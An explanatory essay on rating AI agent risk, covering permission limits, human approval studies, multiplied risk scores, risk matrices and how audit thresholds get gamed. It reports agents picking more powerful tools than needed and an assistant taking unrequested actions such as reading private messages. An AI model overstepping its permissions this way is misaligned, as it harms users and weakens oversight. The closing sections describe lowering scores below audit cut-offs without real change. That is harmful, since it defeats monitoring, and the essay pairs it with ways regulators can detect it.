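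Cutting an agent's permissions can make it less successful at its tasks. In one scenario in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), agents often picked more powerful tools than they needed. A shorter list of allowed tools reduced unsafe behaviour from 40% of runs to none, but task success dropped by 10%.

Approval is harder to rate than permission because it depends on the person who approves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the participants had asked for.

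| Who decides | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The first design would be near the bottom of the OECD's scale of action autonomy, yet 40% of the unrequested actions went ahead. The other two designs made about the same number of requests, but their blocking rates differed by 14 percentage points. Only the difference between the first and last designs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned some later participants to the last group without randomising.

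Yan's study also tests practical labels, which can be easy to understand without improving the decisions people make with them. The rules covered four plain categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

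Approval may work even less well over months of use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people get used to the requests and stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. Another 2025 experiment, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, compared three of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels, but it measured people's trust and privacy concerns, not harm.

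More autonomy need not always mean more harm. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* reports older work by Kaber and Endsley, in which people performed best with low to intermediate automation and worse with none. A company that assumes less autonomy is always safer could make an agent less safe by removing all its autonomy.

### Multiplying ratings

Many companies want one number per agent, so they combine the axes. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a combined score for banks. A reviewer rates impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 (a human approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). Each of the agent's tools also adds 0.5 to 5 points to a tool score, depending on what the tool can do, up to a total of 20.

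risk score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the bottom one. Suppose the refund agent has an impact of 5, an autonomy of 4 and a tool score of 6. Its score is then 14.4, in the bottom tier. A reviewer who rated its impact 6 would get 16.8 and put it in the middle tier.

The multiplication causes a deeper problem. When two agents have the same tools, only impact times autonomy affects which one scores higher. If one has an impact of 3 and an autonomy of 5, its product is 15. If the other has 7 and 2, its product is 14, so the first looks riskier. But autonomy levels are ordinal, so the top level could be assigned 4.5 instead of 5. The first agent's product would then be 13.5 and the order would reverse, although neither agent had changed.

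Starting the autonomy scale at 0 instead of 1 can also reverse a ranking. If the two ratings are multiplied, an agent rated 8 with an autonomy level of 2 scores 16, and one rated 3 with an autonomy level of 5 scores 15. If the autonomy levels run from 0 to 4, the scores become 8 and 12. ARC's tier rule avoids both problems, but its averages, like those in the Autonomous Agency Scale, still depend on the spacing between levels.

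Multiplication makes sense when the quantities have equal-sized units and a real zero. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the average loss. If the refund agent misjudges 1% of requests, 80% of those mistakes get paid and the average wrong payment is $100, the shop loses 80 cents per request on average. Halving any of the three figures would halve the loss. Lassiter and Bent describe a similar score, which multiplies how often an agent breaks its rules by the average severity of the violations, though somebody has to choose the severity weights.

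It is easy to substitute ratings for measured quantities. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They rate its automation at about 0.9, use that rating as the chance that a failure causes harm, and conclude that the software release had a 98% chance of failing. But a level of automation is not a probability, and we can't tell from one loss how likely it was, since a firm with a 1% chance of failure could have suffered the same loss.

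### Risk matrices

Safety managers have long rated hazards with a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether these grids improve decisions. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (less than 10%, for example). Many very different hazards share a colour, and hazards in different cells can have overlapping levels of risk.

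He shows that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss at ranking risks. Suppose a shop rates its AI agents on two axes: the monthly chance of a wrong payment, split at 50%, and the size of the loss, which ranges up to $10,000 and is split at $5,000. Agents below both lines count as low risk, and agents above exactly one line count as medium. An agent with a 60% chance of losing $1,500 has an expected loss of $900 and is rated "medium". Another with a 40% chance of losing $3,500 has an expected loss of $1,400 and is rated "low". If the shop's other agents follow the same pattern, with the loss rising by $1,000 for every ten-point drop in the chance, every "medium" agent has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one.

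This requires likelihood and severity to move in opposite directions. Impact and autonomy could plausibly do something similar for AI agents, because a careful company gives the least freedom to the agents that could do the most damage. Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate their score with 17 invented agents whose impact and autonomy correlate at 0.92, which is an easy case for the score to handle. Impact alone would sort those agents into the same three tiers, so the example can't show that adding autonomy helps.

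Defenders of matrices mostly argue that they are convenient. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they have many limitations but finds them effective for running workshops and presenting data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people also recommend them when data are scarce, and Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, says that defenders often call them the only approach available. That last defence is weak, because anyone who can say that a chance is above 50% has already made a rough estimate and could record that instead of a colour.

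A better defence is that crude scores can beat unaided judgment. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) grants this for simple models that add up weighted factors, provided someone checks their predictions against outcomes. The usefulness of scores also depends on their design. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version whose cells get larger as the risk increases, which the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used it to compare risks answered 11 of 18 questions correctly, compared with the nine expected from guessing if each question offered two choices.

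### When a score decides who gets audited

Developers know where the cut-offs are and can redesign an agent to fall below one, whereas jadeite stays the same whatever geologists call it. The philosopher Ian Hacking described "looping effects", in which people change in response to how others classify them, so the classification no longer fits.

One of Narayanan and Nagaraj's invented agents, which reports on a bank's capital, scores 29.0, just above the top-tier cut-off of 28.5. The top tier requires at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning for monitoring, and the middle tier requires 200. The bank could have staff review the agent's logs every day, which would reduce its autonomy from 4 to 3 and its score to 23.0. If staff actually read the logs, the threshold has improved oversight, as intended. But if the agent has two tools that make reversible changes, the bank could instead merge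 them into one, which would lower the score to 28.0 without changing what the agent can do.

Narayanan and Nagaraj state that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, because they cap the tool score. The cap keeps a harmless agent with 60 read-only tools in the bottom tier. But tools can still move an agent across a cut-off. Without its tools, the capital reporter would score only 24.0 and drop a tier. The impact rating is also open to pressure, because the business unit that owns the agent sets it, though the chief risk officer must countersign. Changing the capital reporter's impact rating from 10 to 9 would also move it down a tier.

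A search found no studies of AI developers designing to a threshold, but carmakers have done it. Japan's fuel-economy rules set an easier target for each heavier weight class. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) found that unusually many models weighed just enough to qualify for an easier target.

Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that using a social indicator to make decisions tends to corrupt it. A risk axis can lose its predictive value in this way. Suppose 2% of the 100 agents with an approval step cause an incident each year, compared with 10% of agents without one. A regulator then exempts every agent with an approval step from audits. Fifty of the riskier agents add an approval step in name only, and their rate stays at 10%. The rate among all agents with an approval step rises to 4.7%, and auditors who trust the label won't check the 50 agents that caused the increase.

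A regulator could watch for this by plotting scores and looking for a cluster just below each cut-off. It could also audit a random sample of the agents in that cluster and send each one a few requests that a careful reviewer would reject.
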